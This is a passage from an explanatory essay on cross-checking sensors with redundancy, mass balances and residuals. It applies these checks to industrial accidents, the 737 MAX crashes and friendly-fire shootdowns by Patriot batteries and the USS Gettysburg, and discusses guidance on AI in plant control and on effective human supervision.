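| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two sensors | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Adding a third sensor therefore lowers both error rates, whereas adding only a second lowers one and raises the other. But identical sensors often share weaknesses. If one in 20 missed alarms comes from a cause that disables all three sensors, such as a blocked shared pipe, the two-of-three rule misses about another 0.05% of dangerous pressures, which is more than it misses through independent failures.

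### Balances and residuals

Different kinds of instrument can check each other through a conservation law. For any vessel,

change in stored mass = mass in − mass out.

The readings from two flow meters and a level sensor measure different things, but together they have to satisfy this equation. The check works best on large imbalances, because small errors in the flow readings add up over time. If the inflow meter reads 1% high on a flow of 100 tonnes an hour, the calculated contents will be 24 tonnes too high after a day.

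A plant with hundreds of instruments has many such equations, and software can test them all together. It finds the state of the plant that best fits the readings, then calculates how far each reading lies from what that state implies. These differences are the residuals:

r = z − Hx̂.

Here z is the list of readings and x̂ is the estimated state. The matrix H describes what each instrument should read in a given state. Software usually computes the x̂ that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals.

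Suppose a pipe splits into two branches that later rejoin, with a flow meter on the inlet, one on each branch and one on the outlet. The state is the flow in the two branches, 60 and 40 litres a second. The inlet and outlet meters should each read the sum of the two, so the rows of H are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). In the first fault in the table, the inlet meter reads 12 litres a second too high. In the second, all four meters read 10% too high because a technician calibrated them for the wrong fluid.

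| Meter | True flow | Reading, inlet meter faulty | Residual | Reading, shared fault | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet | 100 | 112 | 7.2 | 110 | 0 |
| First branch | 60 | 60 | −2.4 | 66 | 0 |
| Second branch | 40 | 40 | −2.4 | 44 | 0 |
| Outlet | 100 | 100 | −4.8 | 110 | 0 |

With the faulty inlet meter, the best-fitting branch flows are 62.4 and 42.4. If normal noise on each meter has a standard deviation of 1, the sum of the squared residuals should average about 2 and exceed 13.8 only once in 1,000 tests. Here the sum is 86.4, so the software raises an alarm. It can then look for the faulty meter by leaving out one at a time. The other three agree exactly when it leaves out the inlet meter, but the discrepancy of 12 remains when it leaves out the outlet meter.

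The fault also affected the residuals of the three working meters, because the wrong reading shifted the estimate towards itself. The software cannot always identify the faulty meter. If one of the two branch meters is wrong, leaving out either branch meter makes the remaining three meters agree, so an engineer would know only that one of the two is faulty.

The shared calibration error leaves every residual at zero. The readings are consistent with a plant that could exist, with flows of 66 and 44, so no comparison among them can expose the error. In general, the test misses any error that equals Hc for some change of state c, because the estimate moves by c. Similarly, a false detail in an MRI image can leave the scanner's measurements unchanged if it lies in the null space. Detecting the calibration error would require another kind of measurement, such as the weight of a tanker filled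 from the pipe.

### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

Three well-known disasters show what happens when these checks are missing or people discount them. In each case, an instrument or rule-based software, not a learned model, gave operators or an automatic system wrong information about something they could not see.

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let out steam and water. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stayed open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed.

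The light showed only whether electric power was reaching the solenoid that operated the valve. The power had gone off, but the valve had stuck open and stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 120,000 litres of coolant, more than a third of the water in the reactor's cooling system, escaped through the valve and another drain line. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open during start-up testing, but nothing on the panel showed the valve's actual position.

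Another reading suggested that the reactor had plenty of water. The level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, was rising. The operators knew that too much water would make the pressure hard to control, so they cut the emergency water supply. But the level was rising because steam bubbles were forming in the reactor and pushing water into the pressurizer. The reading was correct, but the reactor did not have plenty of water. Pressure was falling while the level rose, a combination that George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, said he had never seen before.

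The operators had enough other evidence to discover the leak. One procedure listed a temperature above 93°C in the valve's drain pipe as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 141°C. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, discounted this because the pipe had run hot for some time from a slight valve leak, and he expected it to cool slowly after the valve had opened. The missing water had collected in a sump below the reactor, where an instrument showed a depth of more than 1.8 metres. One operator, Edward Frederick, didn't know where the water came from and recommended turning off the sump pumps in case they were moving radioactive water to another building.

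More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," the operator Craig Faust recalled. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the reactor partly melted, but the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

A sensor on the relief valve itself would have been the most direct check. A running total of water added and lost would also have helped, but only if it included the flow through the valve. Software that treated the valve as closed would have repeated the operators' mistake.

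### The tower level at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that separated light from heavy hydrocarbons. They overfilled a 52-metre tower, and flammable liquid escaped and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

The tower's level sensor covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. It worked by buoyancy, so it could no longer measure the level once the liquid had submerged its float. As the liquid warmed and became less dense, the reading fell. The controller expected the level to drop during heating, so the false reading seemed plausible to him.

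The controller knew the outlet valve was closed, but the display showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower while 20,000 barrels a day were flowing in. Even with that false outflow, a mass balance would have exposed the problem. The two flow readings imply a net inflow of about 105 cubic metres an hour. The tower held about 11.3 cubic metres for each metre of height, so the level should have risen by some 9.3 metres an hour, enough to fill the sensor's whole span in ten minutes.

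The table assumes a constant inflow after the restart at 9:51 a.m. and a starting level of 2.7 metres, the top of the sensor's range. The actual levels come from the CSB's reconstruction.

| Time | Level reading | Level implied by flow readings | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 2.6 m | about 16 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 2.6 m | about 21 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 2.4 m | about 29 m | 43 m |

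The calculated levels are too low because the outflow reading was false, the tower held more liquid at the start than the level sensor could show, and the liquid expanded as it warmed. They are still close enough to show that the tower was flooding. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 48 metres and the level sensor still read 2.4. By then the controller had opened the outlet and more liquid was leaving than entering, but the liquid kept expanding, so the level rose until the tower overflowed. Calculating a level from a mass balance therefore requires allowing for temperature.

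The refinery did not calculate a mass balance. The display showed inflow and outflow on different screens, and the start-up procedure neither required the controller to compare them nor explained how. After an explosion at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven in 1994, British safety regulators had recommended including mass-balance summaries on such displays where appropriate.

The other checks on the level had failed too. The first high-level alarm had been on since the night shift, so it could not signal anything new. A separate backup switch should have triggered another alarm but never did, which helped convince the controller that the level had dropped. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been unreadable for years because of dark residue. Workers had reported the faulty level sensor before the restart, but supervisors postponed the repair because they thought there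 was too little time.

The controller could not realistically be expected to do the arithmetic in his head. BP itself estimated that running his three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal conditions. That day he was also handling a start-up, after working 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days. Software can subtract one flow from another every second, and an alarm based on the difference would not have depended on the level sensor.

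### The angle-of-attack sensor on the 737 MAX

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the aircraft stalls and loses lift. The Boeing 737 MAX had a sensor on each side of the nose to measure it. MCAS, part of the aircraft's flight-control software, pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too high, but it used only one of the two sensors at a time.

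Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, repeatedly pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

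The right sensor was working, and the aircraft's flight recorder stored both sensors' readings. Comparing them would have revealed the error before take-off, since they began to differ shortly after the aircraft started its take-off roll. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled the warning on aircraft without an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen.

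The bad sensor also distorted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, so the pilots saw several warnings, none of which showed that the sensor was at fault. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the figure on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's own transmitter, so it was the same data and not an independent check.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. According to BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, both sensors gave normal values during the take-off roll, and the left one began giving wrong values shortly after lift-off. A check on the ground would have found nothing, so the software would have had to keep comparing the sensors in flight to catch the fault.

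Boeing has since changed MCAS to compare the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more, MCAS stays off and the pilots get a warning. Comparing two readings doesn't show which is right, but MCAS can stay off because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A function that must keep working through a fault needs a third sensor or some other way to identify the correct reading.

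Before the crashes, Boeing and regulators had accepted the dependence on one sensor, with no automatic comparison, partly because they assumed pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction in time. But the pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS, so crews had to diagnose a system they had never heard of. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had regained control of the same aircraft by switching off the motor that MCAS used. Their maintenance report listed the speed and altitude warnings but left out the stall warning and the use of that switch, and the next crew did not know about either.

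### Learned anomaly detectors and soft sensors

Writing H for a whole plant takes a great deal of engineering work, and some relationships are too complicated to write down. A learned anomaly detector estimates them from past data instead. Developers train a network on months of readings from normal operation until it can predict each reading from the others or from the recent past. In use, the software subtracts the prediction from the actual reading:

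r = z − f(z),

where f is the trained network. It combines the residuals into one score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, often one that only a small share of normal data exceeded.

A soft sensor uses the same idea to estimate something that the plant cannot measure continuously. For example, a refinery may send samples of a product to its laboratory only a few times a day. Developers can train a model to predict the laboratory result from temperatures, pressures and flows, then show the controller a new estimate every minute. The estimate looks like any other instrument reading on the screen, but it is calculated from other readings, so a fault in one of them can make it wrong. A soft sensor for the level at Texas City would have been useless as a check if it relied on the faulty level sensor.

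Learned detectors can detect unusual combinations of readings that nobody thought to write a rule for. At Three Mile Island, the rising level and falling pressure might have produced a high anomaly score within minutes. But the score doesn't identify the cause, and engineers often struggle to confirm an alarm that combines hundreds of readings.

Suppose a detector monitors 300 channels and adds up their squared residuals, each measured in units of its normal standard deviation. If the residuals were independent, the total would average 300 in normal operation, with a standard deviation of about 24.5. An alarm threshold three standard deviations above the average would be about 373. If every channel shifts by half a standard deviation, the average total rises to 375, and the alarm will go off about half the time. A controller who then looks through the 300 trends may find nothing unusual in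 any of them. But one sensor that is wrong by eight standard deviations adds only 64 to the total, which usually won't set off the alarm. The detector therefore also needs a separate threshold for each channel.

Real channels are correlated, which makes diagnosis harder still. When one sensor fails, the network's predictions for related channels can change too, just as the faulty inlet meter disturbed the residuals of the other three. The channel with the largest residual is a sensible place to start, but it may not be the faulty one.

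False alarms are also likely to outnumber real ones. A detector that tests the readings every minute with a false alarm rate of 0.1% will raise about 526 false alarms in a year of normal operation. If the plant has one real fault a year, about 0.2% of alarms are correct. In practice, false alarms come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate episodes to investigate.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* therefore advises plants to compare how often a system raises false alarms with how often real faults occur. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies in seven countries jointly issued the guidance in December 2025. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

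### When a fault becomes normal

Plants change constantly as pipes get dirty, staff replace pumps, and raw materials come from new suppliers. A detector trained on old data therefore loses accuracy, a problem called model drift, which CISA lists among the risks of AI. Retraining the detector on recent data can help, but if a sensor is slowly failing, its faulty data can become part of the detector's baseline for normal readings.

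Suppose a pressure sensor drifts upward by 0.1 bar a week. The software compares each reading with the average of a four-week training period, retrains every week, and raises an alarm when the two differ by 0.5 bar. When training ends, the average lags two weeks behind the latest reading, so they differ by 0.2 bar, which grows to 0.3 bar before the next retraining. The alarm never goes off, although the sensor is wrong by 5.2 bar after a year. Without retraining, the software would raise the alarm within a few weeks, but it would also do so after many harmless changes to the plant.

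People adapt in the same way. The crew at Three Mile Island discounted a hot drain pipe because it had been hot for so long. Before retraining the model, engineers can use a mass balance or a freshly calibrated instrument to tell whether the plant has changed or a sensor has drifted, because these references do not adapt.

Past data may also contain bad practice. The CSB examined 19 start-ups at Texas City over five years, including the last one. In 15, workers filled the tower beyond the range of its level sensor, and in only one did they keep both level and pressure within limits. A detector trained on the earlier start-ups would probably have treated an overfilled tower as normal. It might still have flagged three hours of inflow with the outlet closed, but a simple mass balance could have done that without training data.

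### Human checks and fallback controls

CISA recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other sources, such as a vibration or temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is wrong. This addresses the main failure in all three accidents. The time available for this check depends on the application. A controller facing a sudden pressure rise may have seconds. In the guidance's fictional example, software predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, which would give a maintenance team ample time to measure vibration or open the machine.

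The guidance also recommends a human in the loop for important decisions. That alone would not have prevented the explosion at Texas City, where a person was making the decisions but had a false level reading. Controllers also have little time for checks during a start-up, and the students in the simulated chemical plant often skipped checks when they were busy. Simulator training could include wrong advice from the AI, since seeing an aid's errors made people check it more thoroughly in the process-control experiment described earlier.

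CISA recognises that AI in direct control of equipment can cause a problem to escalate before operators notice. It advises plants to set limits, compare alternative sensors, require a person to intervene at set points, and define when to return to conventional automation or manual control. It also says that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

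The guidance suggests that operators ask for a clear account of how an AI reached its output, but calls it an open question whether explanation tools are good enough for operational technology. A fallback to conventional control is useful even if nobody can explain the AI's mistake. The advice is voluntary, though, and a fallback works only if staff keep practising manual control, a skill that the guidance warns they may lose.

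Data-centre cooling is an example of AI control within fixed limits. Google first used software from its AI company DeepMind to recommend cooling settings, which staff then applied. In 2018, the companies described a version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of different settings on energy use, and chose settings that met its safety constraints. The local control system checked each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

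Limits on actions do not protect a cooling system from false readings. If a temperature sensor reads too low, the software may reduce cooling without exceeding any limit. A heat balance offers a separate check, because nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat. If servers draw 1,000 kilowatts and 47.7 kilograms of water a second carries the heat away, the water should warm by about 5°C. If the outlet sensor reads 2°C too low, the measured rise is only 3°C and the water appears to remove just 600 kilowatts, so comparing this figure with the electricity meter reveals the fault. But if the inlet and outlet sensors both read 2°C too low, the measured rise is still 5°C, and the balance holds even though the water is 2°C warmer than the display shows.

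## Radar tracks and identity labels in air defence

Air defence crews cannot use a law of physics to check whose aircraft a radar has detected, as plant operators can use a mass balance to expose a false level reading in a tank. The crews rely on an identity label, usually a symbol on a screen, and may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire. In 2003 and 2024, American crews shot down friendly aircraft after mistaking them for missiles or following a false missile track.

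### How a track gets its label

Once tracking software has linked radar detections into a track, other software classifies it using three kinds of evidence.

One clue to an object's identity is the way it flies. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, compares each track with stored criteria for different targets. These include ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. According to the Australian Army website The Cove, the criteria cover speed, range, altitude, angle of descent and whether the object is one of a pair. Engineers wrote these rules themselves rather than training a model to learn them.

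The software also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which the battery sends a query and a friendly aircraft's transponder returns a code. In 2003, coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply could mean an enemy aircraft, a broken transponder or a fault in the battery's query equipment.

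Other units provide the remaining evidence. A radar aircraft or a headquarters may have already identified the object and can send that identity over a data link. The software has to match that report to the right track, which is difficult when two radars place the same aircraft in slightly different positions.

The operator sees the resulting symbol and can look up details such as speed and height. The echo itself would add little, since a distant aircraft and a missile can both appear as a spot.

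Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where mistakes of identity are much more likely. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, argues that the Army never fully grasped this difference.

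### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had begun its descent and was at about 5,500 metres when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a US investigation also concluded that they had acted in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence.

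Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types available all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's transponder had also failed, most likely because it lost power. The ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, and the navigator later checked that the IFF switches were set correctly. But a switch position, like the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, shows only what someone has commanded, not what the equipment is doing. Some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew could not use the procedure for flying home without IFF because they didn't know theirs had failed. Investigators found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered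 any query during the mission.

Mode 1 might have given the Patriot crew a second chance to identify the aircraft, but they had not loaded the codes for it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis, attributes both problems to the missing data link, which would normally have delivered the Mode 1 codes and other units' identity reports. The voice relay was too slow for checking a track during an apparent attack. The battery therefore depended entirely on Mode 4. However, loading the Mode 1 codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole transponder.

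The Ministry of Defence says that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may cover different intervals. The difference matters because the inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would have been a useful check. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

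### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

Hawley describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it began searching with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

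In Hawley's account, Patriot gave the ballistic missile label to a track that did not correspond to a real object, and the F/A-18 happened to be in the area the interceptor was searching. Summaries of the incident usually say that Patriot classified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. If Hawley's account is right, better recognition of aircraft might not have prevented the incident.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and a case of hindsight bias. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Getting approval would often take too long against a ballistic missile. Patriot fired no more missiles in the campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles arrived.

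### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the two losses with the rest of the campaign. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period, more than 4,000 for each missile.

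Missiles were therefore rare, like explosives in baggage, so even a very accurate classifier could often be wrong when it labelled an object a missile. The table assumes that the software correctly labels all nine missiles.

| Friendly sorties labelled as missiles | False labels | Correct share of missile labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

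For 99% of the labels to be correct, the software could mislabel only about one sortie in 450,000. Several batteries may also track the same aircraft, and each can mislabel it. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot fire units and estimated that they could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If each unit had observed every sortie, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three false labels.

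US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign, and two destroyed friendly aircraft. Wrong engagements were rare relative to sorties, at one per 20,500, but made up 18% of all engagements. These figures count only the labels that led to a launch. If crews rejected other false labels, the labels were less reliable than the engagements. None of the nine real targets was an anti-radiation missile, so the label was wrong the one time a US crew fired at a track labelled as one.

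A track that gives no IFF reply can still be far more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile. Suppose that enemy missiles never reply and that 5% of friendly aircraft also fail to. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, which raises the odds of a missile from 9 in 41,000 to 180 in 41,000, a probability of about 0.4%. The real failure rate in 2003 is not public, but the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises.

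The Tornado's failure to reply also counted as evidence twice. Patriot's software had already used it to classify the aircraft as a missile, a label that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented. A crew that sees the label and then notes the missing reply may treat them as independent evidence, even though the label depends partly on the missing reply.

A missile is much more likely during an attack than on a quiet night, so a monthly average is not the right starting point for every decision. Location also matters, because a track descending towards a friendly air base is more likely to be a returning aircraft. The Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures for its return, but those procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which would give crews evidence that doesn't depend on a transponder.

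### Errors the Army already knew about

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying targets. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the information never reached operator training or battle procedures. Developers assumed that crews would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War made the problem easier to overlook, and the Army then reduced both the experience and the training of its crews. Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he is judging a dispute he took part in. But the Defense Science Board also found that Patriot was too automatic for the conditions and that the Army had trained operators to trust the system's software.

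Hawley doesn't put most of the blame on the crews, who did what their training and commanders had encouraged them to do. An Army inquiry criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment. A crew could therefore pass every assessment without learning to recognise a wrong label.

### The USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. US aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had retaliated sooner than expected. The carrier's group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The Gettysburg then fired at two of the Truman's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned to land on the carrier.

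The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out, and Air Force Times reported the sequence of events. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share positions and identities, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Commanders had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend against drones and missiles, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. Observers on the ship later believed, wrongly, that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets carried the tag "unknown" instead of "friendly".

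The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists symptoms from the investigation, including out-of-date IFF information on the display and replies that did not match tracks from other units. The operators on duty did not know IFF was not working. According to the Washington Times (2025), they had taken over in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were returning, and nobody had told them about the fault.

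Other information was also limited. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. A jet coming in to land on the carrier and a missile aimed at the carrier both fly towards it, so the crew could not tell them apart by heading alone.

The Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles and fired the first of two missiles at about 11:25 p.m. UTC. The first missile destroyed a Super Hornet after its two crew members had ejected. Both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another Super Hornet. The ship had also targeted a third but did not fire at it.

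At 11:25, the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the ship had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off an engagement. An order would probably have come too late for the first jet, but the delay left other aircraft exposed. TWZ also reports that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

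Investigators blamed the captain most and judged that the information available did not justify his decision to fire. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s*, they also criticised people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly.

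U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg. The ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. The summary does not mention the faults in IFF or Link 16, but a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting software deficiencies.

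### A wrong label and a failed source

The American crews made similar mistakes for different reasons.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Super Hornet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the crew believed | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | Anti-ship cruise missile |
| Main technical faults | Loose criteria and a failed transponder on the aircraft | False track from radar interference | Faulty IFF and data link on the ship |
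| How the launch happened | Crew fired in self-defence | Automatic launch after an order to make launchers ready | Captain decided to fire |
| What the crew did not know | The aircraft's IFF had failed | Ready status would cause a launch | The ship's IFF had failed |

Excess trust in a classifier explains much of the Tornado's loss. The software labelled the track an anti-radiation missile, and its operators had learned to act on such labels. On the Gettysburg, the crucial error was treating missing information as evidence. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. These causes overlap, since the Tornado's crew also had a fault they didn't know about, and the Gettysburg's crew also relied too much on their equipment.

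Suppose that one in ten unidentified tracks approaching a ship under attack is hostile. If IFF is working and 5% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, the lack of a reply raises the probability that a track is hostile to 69%. If the ship's IFF is broken, neither friendly nor hostile aircraft appear to reply, so the probability stays at 10%. An operator who thinks there is an even chance that IFF has failed should put the probability at about 17%. Just knowing that the equipment had been unreliable for weeks should therefore have made the crew much less confident that a track was hostile because it didn't reply.

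Findings on more recent incidents are too limited for a similar comparison. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during Iranian attacks in March 2026, and that all six aircrew survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet of the shootdown, and says it was unclear whether the F-15Es had IFF switched on. According to Janes, a report that a single jet shot down all three is uncorroborated. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) says the Congressional Research Service lists the losses as friendly fire, but this listing does not establish whether the cause was a wrong radar label, a failed IFF exchange or something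 else.

On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

### When a human veto counts as supervision

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control over engagements, supported by new software, displays and training. More control would help only if operators could tell a false label from a true one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held their fire, but they had no working source of information that contradicted the label. Before the F/A-18 was lost, commanders had used the standby setting to add a human decision, but the tactical director gave an order that unintentionally released the missile.

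Operators who can veto a label may also reject a correct one. In the 2022 baggage experiment, screeners ignored 42% to 54% of true alarms. If Patriot crews had rejected true labels that often, four or five of the nine ballistic missiles would have got through. Soldiers under attack would probably behave differently, but the comparison shows why an assessment of a veto needs to count the missiles it might let through as well as the friendly aircraft it might save.

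Hawley accepts that some attacks require automatic fire, especially when many ballistic missiles arrive at once and people cannot keep up. He objects to calling a system supervised just because someone is sitting in front of it. US policy has long required "positive human control" over such weapons without clearly defining it. In his experience, developers and users think little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" meets the requirement. He regards an automated system with a badly trained crew as fully automatic in practice.

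According to a 2007 report, supervision is effective only if soldiers make the firing decision themselves rather than uncritically accepting the system's recommendation. An army could test this in a simulator by giving crews both true and false identity labels and measuring how often they reject each kind. It cannot learn these rates from a written rule that a person must approve each launch.

Hawley stresses better training more than any other remedy, but it is hard to provide. After the 2003 losses, General Michael Vane asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect crews to stay vigilant in those conditions. He recommends long practice with difficult and ambiguous cases, so that operators learn when the software is likely to be wrong. Simulators help, but the rare situations that most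 need human judgment are also the hardest to simulate.

The Army tried several remedies together when it tested new Patriot software in the mid-2000s. One was a larger command post at battalion level, meant to give those who decide on a launch a fuller picture of the airspace. Hawley reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, still happened too often. The crews had not reached the required standard before the test began, so no one could tell from the results whether the new command post and software would work with well-trained people.

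By 2017, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight of launch decisions and was teaching crews to question a track's classification. But Hawley found that training was not much longer than before, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned.

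Showing crews the status of each identity source would address the Gettysburg's main problem more directly. After the Tornado's loss, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. He also wanted a controller to query each aircraft after take-off and confirm that it replied. The query is the stronger measure because it tests the whole exchange, including the transponder's power supply, while a warning light can detect only the faults its designers anticipated.

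A ship or battery could apply the same principle to its own equipment by displaying the time since an aircraft already known to be friendly last gave a valid IFF reply. This would be more useful than a light showing that the IFF unit has power, which would not have revealed the out-of-date information on the Gettysburg's display. If no known friend had replied for ten minutes, the crew would have reason to stop treating a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. The display should also show which evidence produced a label, so that operators don't count the same missing reply twice.

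Status displays would not have corrected Patriot's loose classification criteria or removed the false missile track. Tighter criteria could have prevented the Tornado's misclassification without taking any of the crew's time, although they might also exclude a real missile of an unexpected type. Someone therefore has to adjust the criteria for each campaign and make sure isolated batteries receive the changes. McCarthy notes that headquarters could have sent such instructions by voice before the engagement, even without a data link.

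The Army's procedures made equipment faults easier to correct than failures of supervision. When a test exposed a hardware or software problem, the programme manager had to submit a plan to fix it before the equipment could enter service, and an independent evaluator monitored progress. The evaluator could report a training problem to the responsible commands but could not require them to solve it. Hawley writes that the request to release the new Patriot software mostly ignored the human errors and poor training exposed in testing.

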